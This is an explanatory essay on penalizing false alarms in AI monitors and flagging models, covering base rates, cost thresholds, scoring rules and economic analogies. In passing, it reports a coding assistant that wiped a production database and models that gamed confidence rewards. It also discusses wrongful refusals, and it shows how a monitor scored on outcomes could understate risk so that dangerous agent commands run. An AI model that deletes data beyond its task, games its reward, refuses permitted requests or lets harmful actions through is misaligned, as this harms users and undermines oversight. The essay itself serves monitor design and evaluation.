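# Should AI monitors and flagging models be penalized for false alarms?

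## What counts as a false alarm, and who bears its cost

Software companies, police forces and websites increasingly use AI models to detect problems. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write text) may search new code for bugs, refuse dangerous requests, or refer a case to a person. It may also watch an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in steps by running commands and using other software. A *flag* is any act by which a model signals a suspected problem. A *flagging model* is any model that developers train to raise flags, about others' work or its own, and a *monitor* is a model used to check the inputs, outputs or actions of another model or of users. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a flag where there was no real problem. A *miss*, or false negative, is a real problem that the model did not flag.

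Whoever trains a flagging model must decide how heavily to penalize false alarms. Without a penalty, the model does best by flagging everything, but if the penalty is too large, it does best by flagging nothing and misses the problems it was supposed to catch.

Flags differ in strength. The mildest is raising a concern. OpenAI has an automated reviewer that reads every code change its engineers propose and comments where it suspects a bug, and the engineer may act on the comment or ignore it. Refusing is stronger. For example, a chatbot may decline to say which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed. A monitor that blocks an agent's command before it runs has much the same effect on the agent's owner. Escalating brings in another person, as when a model that moderates a website's comments passes a doubtful one to a human moderator. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the model's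 choice as weighing the chance of a wrong decision, and how much harm it would do, against the time escalating would take from somebody else.

Who bears the burden of a false alarm depends on what the AI was doing. A wrong comment on a piece of code takes an engineer time to read and check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, count the effort of checking separately from the damage a false alarm does, since someone has to check the correct comments too. A wrongful refusal falls on the person who asked. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. It favors answering because most people who ask are probably curious or concerned about safety, and assuming malice would insult them.

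When a flag is escalated, the burden of a false alarm can fall on someone who never dealt with the model. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that police in Roseville, California, found 71% of 1,427 alerts from the town's AI license-plate cameras were wrong. The alerts marked vehicles as stolen or used in a felony, so each of the roughly 1,000 wrong alerts cast suspicion on someone's car. The burden also depends on what the system does with a flag. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on software that finds unauthorized AI agents on office computers, puts the time a security analyst loses to a false alarm at a few minutes. If the system instead sends the computer's user a notice to acknowledge, the same error interrupts someone who did nothing wrong.

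### Error rates and base rates

A flagging decision has four possible outcomes.

| | The model flags | The model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Real problem** | Correct flag (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **No problem** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence (true negative) |

*Recall* is the share of real problems that the model flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and the *base rate* is the share of all checked cases that are real problems. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models that watch other models for misbehavior, scores each monitor on its false-positive rate and its miss rate, which is one minus recall. A good monitor keeps both low, because misses leave misbehavior undetected and many false alarms overwhelm the people who oversee the system.

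A monitor can do well on both scores while most of its flags are wrong. Recall describes only the top row of the table and the false-positive rate only the bottom row, so neither moves when harmless cases become more common. Precision draws on both rows and does move. The conversion, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses to correct monitors' scores for realistic conditions, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

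*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated records of coding agents at work, some of which included a rogue action such as sending secrets to an outside server. One monitor, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini model with instructions to judge each step, caught 103 of 108 rogue runs (95.4% recall) and flagged six of 108 clean ones (a 5.6% false-positive rate). In that evenly split test, 103 of its 109 flags were right. But in the larger collection that the researchers built to resemble deployment, only 8.1% of runs are rogue. Out of 10,000 runs at that rate, the monitor would catch about 773 of the 810 rogue runs and flag about 515 of the 9,190 clean ones. About 60% of its flags would then be right (its precision).

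Now suppose that one run in a thousand is rogue. Out of 100,000 runs, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 rogue ones and also flags 5,594 of the 99,900 clean ones. Its precision is now about 1.7%, although the monitor itself hasn't changed, and anyone reading its alerts goes through about 59 false ones for each real one.

The lower of these base rates seems the better guess for most deployments, and it may still be too high. Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% conservative because other benchmarks and industry reports show agents failing more often. But benchmarks are designed to find failures, and an agent that fails at its task hasn't necessarily gone rogue. A company would also presumably stop using coding agents that went rogue in one run out of twelve.

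Other detectors' precision also drops sharply when the runs they should flag are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a detector with a precision of at least 97% on a test set in which 87% of runs fail. With a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the same detector would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector that raises 12 false alerts for every true one when attackers have hijacked 2% of runs. When they have hijacked 0.1%, its precision is 0.4%.

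A single false-positive rate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on which harmless cases the monitor sees. At a 2% base rate, the hijacking detector's precision is 0.117 if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 0.039 if all of them are hard to tell from attacks. The *StepShield* monitor flagged 5.6% of clean runs on one set but 36.4% on another whose clean runs were harder for it, and its recall on that second set was only 62%. The 5.6% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only six false alarms in 108 runs. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 12%, and that range alone puts precision at the 8.1% base rate between about 40% and 75%.

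### Three things called false

This arithmetic counts every false alarm the same way, as a case where the model flagged something and nothing was wrong. But people use "false" to mean at least three different things, and a penalty that suits one may be a bad idea for another.

A flag can be reasonable and still prove wrong. *Detecting Shadow AI* includes a case designed to show this. An unauthorized AI agent and a harmless program run the same script and make the same pattern of network connections, but they contact different remote services. A detector that cannot see the remote service has to treat them alike. If it flags both, one flag is a false alarm, but penalizing that flag can only train the detector to stop flagging both, so it would miss the real agent. The paper's own detector avoids the false alarm because it also identifies the remote service, and it flags only the agent. Anthropic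 applies a similar standard to a model that helps someone who lied about their purpose. The model has behaved reasonably if it acted on a sensible interpretation of the information it had, even if that information later proves false.

A *meritless flag* was unreasonable on the evidence available when the model raised it. Felicia and colleagues also tested a monitor made of 847 text-matching rules, which flagged 77.8% of the clean runs. Its recall on the rogue runs was 86%, but more than three-quarters of those alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Scoring by outcome counts these early alerts as catches, though they had no better grounds than the false alarms. So a penalty based only on outcomes will punish some reasonable flags and reward some meritless ones that happened to be right.

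Some flags are raised in bad faith, meaning that the flagger knows there is no problem or makes up the evidence for one. In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and attached what looked like the output of a debugging session. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, the function named in the report did not exist and the debugging session was fake. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said he had wasted far too much time on it. Even in a case like this, intent is hard to establish. Stenberg complained more broadly that maintainers end up corresponding with someone who merely relays a chatbot's answers, and such a person may believe them. When a model raises the flag by itself, fabricated evidence may be the closest available thing to a test of bad faith.

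Curl's later experience suggests that the kind of false report can matter more than the number. By April 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and only 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. The rest were false alarms in the strict sense. Yet the project no longer considered junk reports a problem, and more of the false alarms now identified ordinary bugs.

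All of these distinctions assume that somebody can tell whether there was a real problem, but people often disagree. The human annotators for *PreAct-Bench* rated on a scale from 0 to 5, and their average agreement was 0.469, where 1 would mean complete agreement. A penalty based on such ratings will sometimes punish a model for a judgment that some of the annotators shared.

### Where a cost can fall

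Developers can penalize false alarms through the training reward, a threshold they set after training, or what happens to the model once people are using it.

In reward-based training, also known as reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure gives each of the model's answers a number, the reward. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. A *penalty* is a subtraction from the score, so the model learns to do less of whatever lost points. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), for example, a model that interviews simulated patients loses 2.0 points for missing a safety warning sign and 1.5 for rating a case as less urgent than it is. None of the eight safety penalties is for rating a case as more urgent than it is, so taken by themselves they push the model toward raising alarms.

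The reward can also include penalties that nobody chose. Many developers score a model's answers with a second model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that refuse or admit uncertainty, so training on their preferences produces models that assert things confidently. If that is right, this training already penalizes some refusals.

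Telling a model about a penalty affects its behavior much less than training it with one, at least in a closely related problem. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models rarely abstained from answering math problems, even when their instructions warned of penalties as large as 100 for a wrong answer. Including the penalty in the training reward did change their behavior, and different penalties produced models suited to different levels of risk. These penalties were for wrong answers, so the result applies to false alarms only by analogy.

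A *threshold* is the probability of a real problem above which a model flags a case. Many monitors score how suspicious a case looks, and an operator can decide afterward how high the score must be to trigger an alert, without changing the model. The right threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are relative to misses. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle.

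In deployment, the penalty for false alarms can fall on a tool's makers. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a system that shows engineers automatic warnings about their code, with a button marked "Not useful." When complaints about a checking program pass a 10% limit, the team that runs the system switches the program off until its makers improve it. The program changes only if they change it. Google also lets the recipient define the error. A warning is an "effective false positive" if the engineer took no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct. One program drew a complaint about once a week, although the warning was correct every time. Its makers reworded the message, and the complaints stopped. If those complaints had gone straight into a training reward, they would have taught a model to suppress a correct warning.

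### The case for a penalty and the case against

One argument for penalizing false alarms is that each one takes up somebody's time, and people who receive too many stop trusting the source and leave even its correct flags unread. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, users lose trust in a detector after about a day if it interrupts every software build, though this reads as a practitioner's estimate rather than a measurement. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall in OpenAI's reviewer because engineers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

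Monitors can also do harm by failing to report a danger. Felicia and colleagues describe an AI coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025, during what should have been a routine migration. A monitor that has learned to flag only when it is nearly certain will miss some accidents of this kind. Someone who receives a false alarm can complain at once, while a miss may go unnoticed until the damage appears, so a penalty based on complaints will tend to discourage flagging.

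In the *StepShield* test, OpenAI's o4-mini flagged only one of the 108 clean runs, against six for GPT-4.1-mini, but it missed 13 of the rogue runs, against five. If 8.1% of runs are rogue, switching to o4-mini avoids about seven false alarms for each additional miss. If one run in a thousand is rogue, it avoids more than 600. These are two different models, not one model under two penalties, but a penalty on false alarms that works as intended produces the same sort of tradeoff. Whether the tradeoff is a good one depends on how much damage a miss would do and on whether a false alarm takes up a minute of an engineer's time or sends police to a student holding a bag of Doritos, as happened in an October 2025 incident described in Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. The developer has to decide how many additional misses to accept in return for fewer false alarms,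 whether to penalize a reasonable mistake as heavily as a meritless flag, and whether to apply the penalty in the reward, the threshold or deployment.

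## How a penalty changes when a model should flag

A monitor reads a command that a coding agent is about to run and estimates the probability that the command is harmful as $p$. It can flag the command or stay silent. Say that it earns $b$ points for a correct flag, loses $c$ points for a false alarm, loses $m$ points for a miss, and scores zero for staying silent about a harmless command. If it flags, it gains $b$ with probability $p$ and loses $c$ with probability $1-p$. If it stays silent, it loses $m$ with probability $p$. A monitor that maximizes its expected score therefore flags when

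$$pb - (1-p)c > -pm$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(b+c+m) > c$, so flagging pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c+m}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same rule for any table of costs with two actions and two states of the world.

| Correct flag ($b$) | False alarm ($c$) | Miss ($m$) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
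| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (flag everything) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (never flag) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (flag everything) |

The first point of penalty does the most. Going from $c=0$ to $c=1$ raises the threshold by 0.5, and the next eight points add only 0.4. A developer who wants a particular threshold $t$, with $b=1$ and no penalty for misses, should set $c = t/(1-t)$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this penalty for tests in which a model may either answer or say "I don't know," where answering takes the place of flagging. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. The formula gives 3, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes.)

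The threshold depends only on the ratios between the rewards and penalties. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a model 0.15 for a correct answer and takes away 0.85 for a wrong one, which sets the same threshold, 0.85, as a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 5.7. The reward for a catch and the penalty for a miss enter the formula only as a sum, so in theory giving ten points for catching a problem has the same effect as taking away ten for missing it.

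In the last two rows of the table, the developer scores only one kind of error, and the best policy ignores the evidence. To avoid this, Elkan's condition requires that a wrong decision always be penalized more than the right decision would have been in the same case. A developer can easily break this condition by accident. For example, a developer who wants a code reviewer to be brief might deduct a point for every comment, right or wrong, and give no credit for the bugs it finds, which makes never commenting the reviewer's best policy.

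In practice, a model can stop flagging at a lower penalty than the formula implies. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tested a filter for malicious edits with false-alarm penalties from 1 to 50 times the penalty for a miss. At 30 times, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.97. But above 30, the threshold that worked best on the data was 1, and the filter no longer distinguished vandalism from other edits. Presumably too few of its highest scores were reliable enough to justify a flag at such high penalties.

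### Matching the penalty to the real cost

If the points match the real consequences, a model that maximizes its score also does the most good for the people who depend on it. Suppose each comment from a code reviewer takes an engineer ten minutes to check, and each bug the reviewer misses adds five hours of work later. If the chance of a bug is $p$, staying silent adds an average of $300p$ minutes, so the reviewer should comment whenever $p$ exceeds 10/300, or about 3.3%. (In the formula, $c=10$, $m=300$ and $b=-10$, because even a correct comment takes ten minutes to check.) With $b=1$, $c=9$ and $m=0$, the same reviewer would not comment on code that had a 50% chance of containing a bug, which would save the engineer ten minutes of checking but add an average of 150 minutes of work later.

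Elkan warns that it is easy to measure different costs from different baselines. A developer might credit the reviewer with the five hours it saves by catching a bug and also penalize it five hours for missing one. Counting the same five hours twice lowers the threshold from 3.3% to 1.7%.

Ten minutes may also be too low an estimate, because it leaves out the engineer's loss of trust. At a 3.3% threshold, the least certain comments are wrong 29 times out of 30, and the harm from one more false alarm depends on how many the engineer has already seen. The formula leaves this out because it treats each case separately. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such independent decisions from those that share a fixed quota, such as beds in an intensive care unit. A team that can investigate only twenty alerts a day has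 a quota, and should look at the twenty most serious cases whatever threshold the formula gives.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that the harm from an error can also vary from case to case, and that the threshold should then vary too. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves a payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. By the same reasoning, a monitor should flag a command that could delete a production database at a much lower probability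 than one that could delete a temporary file.

Many researchers never decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, the most common measure of a yes-or-no classifier was accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy counts false alarms and misses equally, which implies a threshold of 0.5. Flores and colleagues calculate that in prostate cancer screening, this amounts to treating erectile dysfunction from unnecessary treatment as half as bad as death.

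*Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It recommends stating a threshold in the instructions instead, even an arbitrary one. An arbitrary threshold makes sense for a general test of many companies' models. But a company that deploys one monitor for one purpose knows much more about the harm its errors cause, so a threshold based on a rough estimate of that harm seems better than an arbitrary one.

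### The probability has to be right

The formula turns a probability into a decision about whether to flag, but a penalty doesn't ensure that the model's probability is accurate. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its predictions are true. If a monitor gives a probability of 90% to each of a large set of cases and only 60% of them are real problems, a threshold of 0.9 will produce four times as many false alarms among them as the developer intended. Models may also apply their own thresholds. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B declined to answer when its confidence was below about 39%, without being told to, and only partly followed the thresholds it was given.

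The formula has no separate term for the base rate because $p$ already includes it. As a result, $p$ will be too high if problems are rarer in deployment than in training. Elkan corrects for this by multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For example, a monitor trained on equal numbers of rogue and clean runs might give a run a 0.9 probability of being rogue, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 8.1% of runs are rogue in deployment, as in the larger *StepShield* collection, the corrected probability is 44%. If one in a thousand is rogue, it is 0.9%. The correction assumes that rogue and clean runs each look the same in deployment as in training. A developer who skips it will get far more false alarms than the penalty was meant to allow, and may wrongly conclude that the penalty was too small.

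### Asking for review

Many monitors have a third option, which is to ask a person to decide before anything happens. Suppose that a review costs $r$ points, that the reviewer always finds the truth, and that a real problem found this way still earns $b$. The expected score for asking is $pb - r$. Asking is better than staying silent when $pb - r > -pm$, and better than flagging when $r < (1-p)c$. The monitor should therefore ask for review when

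$$\frac{r}{b+m} < p < 1-\frac{r}{c}$$

The monitor stays silent below this band and flags without asking for review above it. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general version of this rule and the condition for the band to exist, $r < c(b+m)/(b+c+m)$. When both errors carry a penalty of 1, the rule reduces to one that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, under Chow's rule, a review penalty of 0.2 means handing over every case with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

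The larger the penalty for review, the fewer cases the monitor should send to review. With $b=1$, $m=9$ and $c=10$, the flagging threshold without review is a probability of 0.5. With a review penalty of 1, the monitor should send cases with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 to review. A penalty of 4 narrows that range to between 0.4 and 0.6, and a penalty of 5 eliminates it. With no penalty, the monitor should send every uncertain case to review, so there should be a penalty for using the reviewer's time, just as there should be for using the recipient's.

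The review band need not be centered on the old threshold. With $b=1$, $m=9$ and $c=1$, a monitor without review flags everything above a probability of 0.09. If each review carries a penalty of 0.5, the monitor sends cases between 0.05 and 0.5 to review. It would otherwise have flagged cases in most of that range, so here review mainly prevents false alarms.

Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the band. If the reviewer in the example with a band from 0.1 to 0.9 overlooks 20% of real problems but never objects to a harmless case, the band shrinks to between 0.125 and 0.75, because asking the reviewer about a probable problem now risks missing it. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) recommends a similar rule in medicine. Doctors should withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without further tests above a higher one, and test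 only in between. Both limits depend on the test's reliability and risks.

### Scoring the probability instead of the flag

A developer can also ask the model for a probability and score that, leaving an operator to set the threshold for flagging according to how harmful false alarms are compared with missed problems. The score must be one that the model can't improve by reporting a probability different from its actual estimate. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau faced this problem with forecasters, who could be tempted into "playing the system" instead of forecasting what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed penalizing the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened.

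For a flag, let $q$ be the probability that the model states, and count a real problem as 1 and a harmless case as 0. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the problem is real and $q^2$ if it isn't. If the model believes that the true probability is $p$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. If a model assigns a 30% chance to a problem and reports 30%, its expected penalty is 0.21. Reporting 50% raises the penalty to 0.25, reporting zero raises it to 0.30, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.70. The model therefore has no incentive to exaggerate the risk to get attention or understate it to avoid blame.

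*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule *proper* if honest reports get the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if only honest reports do. Some natural-looking rules are not proper, such as scoring a model by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Under that rule, a model that believes there is a 60% chance of a problem expects a score of 0.52 if it reports 60% and 0.60 if it reports 100%.

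Flores and colleagues restate an older result that the Brier score equals, up to a constant factor, the average loss across all thresholds from 0 to 1, with the costs of false alarms and misses set to match each threshold. The score therefore rewards a model for being useful to many operators. But it gives thresholds that no operator would choose as much weight as realistic ones, so they also derive a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

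In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a language model to answer questions. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that result and its stated confidence. If it honestly states its confidence $p$, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so it does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it would not reliably reward this behavior. A model with a 50% chance of being right would expect to gain 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 to the logarithmic penalty, so it would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and state zero confidence, which scores zero.

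On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 with the Brier term. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On unfamiliar sets of questions the gap was still 0.21, so good calibration on the training task didn't fully carry over. The form of the reward matters too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards for correctness that vary with stated confidence, and reports that models gamed the confidence score on practical datasets.

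A monitor that gives a probability for every command it sees can be trained on the Brier score alone, because it doesn't choose which commands to score. A code reviewer chooses what to comment on, so if the Brier score were its whole reward, it could get a perfect score by pointing out only trivial, unmistakable errors. It also needs a reward for finding bugs that matter.

### When the grades are wrong

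Grading errors change the threshold. Suppose that $b=1$, $c=1$ and $m=0$, so the threshold should be 0.5, but graders mark 20% of correct flags as false alarms. A flag on a real problem then earns an average of $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$ points instead of 1. Flagging raises the expected score when $0.6p - (1-p) > 0$, or $p > 0.625$. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a general result that gives the same threshold, $0.5/0.8$.

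The same grading error does far more damage when the penalty is heavy. At $c=9$ the threshold should be 0.9, but a flag on a real problem now earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ on average. The model's best policy is therefore never to flag, even when it is certain of a problem. With these graders, any penalty above 4 has that effect. The error barely changes a low threshold. With $c=1$ and $m=9$, the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.11, assuming the graders also fail to count silence about those same problems as a miss.

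A developer who knows the graders' error rate can correct for it. Natarajan and colleagues show that when graders reject 20% of real problems, giving false alarms a weight of 0.4 and misses a weight of 0.6 restores the threshold of 0.5. In the example, this cuts the penalty from 1 to about 0.67. To restore a threshold of 0.9, the penalty must fall from 9 to about 2.6. But the correction assumes that graders are equally likely to reject any real problem. Suppose they reject half of the subtle bugs and none of the obvious ones. A model with an intended threshold of 0.5 then gains nothing by flagging a subtle bug, even when it is certain, and lowering the penalty for all flags would make it too quick to flag obvious bugs.

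The Brier score has the same weakness because it rewards a model for predicting the grade. If a model has learned that graders reject one in five real problems, it scores best on average by reporting 80% confidence, even when it is certain there is a problem.

Some misses are never discovered. If only one in ten is discovered, a penalty of 9 for a discovered miss averages 0.9 across all misses. With $b=1$ and $c=1$, this raises the threshold from 0.09 to 0.34, so the model doesn't flag many problems that it should. Raising the penalty for discovered misses tenfold would fix this, but the developer would first have to know what share of misses goes undiscovered, perhaps by having people check a random sample of the cases that the model didn't flag.

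A flag can also prevent the harm it warns of, and then look like a false alarm. Suppose that operators block a command whenever the monitor reports at least an 80% chance of an accident, and that it estimates the risk of running one command at 90%. If it reports 90%, the operators block the command, no accident happens, and its Brier penalty is 0.81. If it reports 79%, the command runs, and its expected penalty is only 0.10. A monitor trained on actual outcomes would learn to understate the risk and let dangerous commands run.

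*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is usually not honest. An honest forecast here is one that matches the forecaster's belief once the forecast has had its effect. For yes-or-no questions, scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, provided that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. A hard cutoff at 80% breaks that condition. In the example, no honest forecast exists, because the risk is zero if the monitor's forecast is 80% or more and 90% if it is lower. The developer can avoid this by asking the monitor whether the command would cause harm if nobody stopped it, and by running blocked commands in an isolated copy of the system to find out.

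## Economic models of reporters who respond to sanctions

Economists have modeled how fines and rewards affect whether banks, plaintiffs and employees report suspected problems. Their models extend the threshold formula to include the reporter's own costs and interests, as well as the reactions of whoever receives the reports, who may investigate less when most reports are worthless. None of these economic models is about AI, so applying them to a flagging model is an inference. Each result carries over only if the assumption behind it is also true of a trained model, which has a reward but no wages or reputation.

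### Fines for silence

American banks must report transactions that they suspect are money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models this as a game between a bank and a government agency. The bank can pay to examine a transaction for signs of laundering, but the signs are not conclusive. It then decides whether to file a report. The agency sees whether there is a report, but not how suspicious the transaction looked, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report, but not for reporting a legal transaction.

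Suppose that 10% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's examination gives the right answer 90% of the time. A transaction that looks suspicious then has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one that looks clean has a 1.2% chance. Suppose also that the agency discovers the truth about 82% of reported transactions and 2% of unreported ones, and that each report takes $100 of staff time. These figures are illustrative but satisfy the model's conditions. If the bank doesn't report a clean-looking transaction, its chance of a fine is 2% of 1.2%, or about one in 4,100. Once the fine exceeds $410,000, reporting even clean-looking transactions is cheaper for the bank than staying silent.

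A very small fine doesn't work either, because the bank would rather risk the fine than pay for examinations. If each examination costs $18, the fine has to be at least $20,000.

| Fine for unreported laundering | What the bank does | Share of laundering the agency uncovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Examines nothing, reports nothing | 16.4% |
| $20,000 to $410,000 | Examines everything, reports what looks suspicious | 74% |
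| Above $410,000 | Examines everything, reports everything | 16.4% |

When the bank reports every transaction, the agency learns nothing from the reports and has to spread its effort evenly over suspicious and clean-looking transactions. It uncovers no more laundering than it would with no reports, and the money spent on examinations and paperwork is wasted. Takáts proves more generally that if fines within some range increase prosecutions, fines above that range bring prosecutions back down to their original level.

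The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm rises by 20%, the agency in this example should investigate 20% more, which makes silence riskier for the bank. The highest fine that works then drops from $410,000 to about $342,000. By the same reasoning, a developer who starts auditing more of the cases a monitor did not flag should reduce the penalty for each miss the audit finds.

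Takáts notes that American banks filed more and more reports while prosecutions fell after 1999, which fits the model but could have other causes. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not just more low-quality ones. Stronger enforcement evidently doesn't always push banks to report everything.

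Information is lost in Takáts's model because each report is a plain yes or no. A flagging model can attach a probability to each flag. If the probabilities are accurate, it could flag every command without obscuring the most suspicious ones, since its reader could start with those and stop when time ran out. Takáts's result still applies to a monitor whose users see only an alert, or whose stated probabilities are unreliable.

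In another respect, a trained model is more likely than a bank to flag everything. When the fine is moderate, the bank doesn't report clean-looking transactions because each report costs it $100. A trained model loses nothing by raising a flag unless the developer penalizes it for flagging. If reports cost nothing in Takáts's model, the highest workable fine is zero, so any penalty for misses makes the reporter flag everything.

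Training may also hide the harm from excessive flagging. In the economic model, the agency has less effort to spend on each report when the bank reports everything, but a grader in training may read the thousandth flag as carefully as the first. The flagging model's recall then looks excellent until busy people start to use it. A developer could test for this by giving the grader only as much time as the real readers will have.

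### A charge for each report

Takáts suggests lower fines, or a "safe harbor" in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines for a certain period. He also proposes charging banks a fee for every report, because each report makes the others slightly less informative and a bank otherwise has no reason to care about that. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, because the fee only has to make each additional report more expensive.

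Adding a fee for each report can make a fine effective when no fine would work alone. Suppose that each examination costs $900 instead of $18. The bank will examine transactions only if the fine is at least $510,000, but it reports everything if the fine is above $410,000, so no fine works alone. A $100 fee doubles the cost of a report. With that fee, a fine between $520,000 and $820,000 makes the bank examine every transaction and report only the suspicious ones.

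The equivalent for a flagging model is a small deduction for every flag, right or wrong, and a larger one for every miss. A model that loses 1 point per flag and 30 per miss should flag whenever the probability of a problem exceeds 1/30, or 3.3%, the same threshold as in the earlier code-reviewer example.

The advantage of such a charge over a penalty for false alarms is that nobody has to decide which flags were false. Suppose a developer plants known bugs in code and trains a model to find them. The developer can tell which planted bugs the model missed, but an additional flag could be a false alarm or a real bug that nobody knew about. The charge treats both alike, so it can't teach the model that flagging the real bug was a mistake. Its weakness is that undiscovered misses raise the threshold even more than in the earlier example. If the developer discovers only one miss in ten, the threshold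 rises from 3.3% to 33%.

### Penalties for losing

A lawsuit is also a kind of report, in which a plaintiff tells a court that someone has caused harm. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*, ask whether a plaintiff who loses should pay a penalty. In their model, each plaintiff knows the probability $p$ of winning, but the defendant does not. A winner receives an award $x$, a loser pays a penalty $y$, and a trial costs the plaintiff $k$. Suing pays when $px - (1-p)y > k$, or

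$$p > \frac{y+k}{x+y}$$

Without trial costs, this reduces to the threshold formula, where the award is the reward for a correct flag and the penalty is what the reporter loses for a false alarm.

Their example has two people who are equally likely to suffer an injury. One would have a 30% chance of winning in court and the other an 80% chance. A trial costs each side $20,000. If the award is $100,000 and losing plaintiffs pay no penalty, anyone with more than a 20% chance of winning should sue, so both do. A penalty of about $14,300 would deter the weaker plaintiff. But it would also reduce what a potential injurer expects to pay per injury, including trial costs, from $75,000 to about $48,600, which would weaken the injurer's incentive to be careful.

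Polinsky and Rubinfeld therefore raise the award along with the penalty. With an award of $174,000 and a penalty of $46,000, the stronger plaintiff still gains by suing, but the weaker one does not. The injurer again expects to pay $75,000, and total trial costs fall by half. The argument also works if the parties can settle, although the penalty then keeps weak cases from going to trial rather than from being filed.

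If the award stays at $100,000, a penalty of $300,000 also deters the stronger plaintiff, who may have a good claim and lose one time in five only because courts make mistakes. The formula uses the chance of winning rather than the merit of the claim, so a large enough penalty deters good claims as readily as bad ones. In the same way, a large enough penalty deters a flagging model from raising correct flags when its graders are unreliable.

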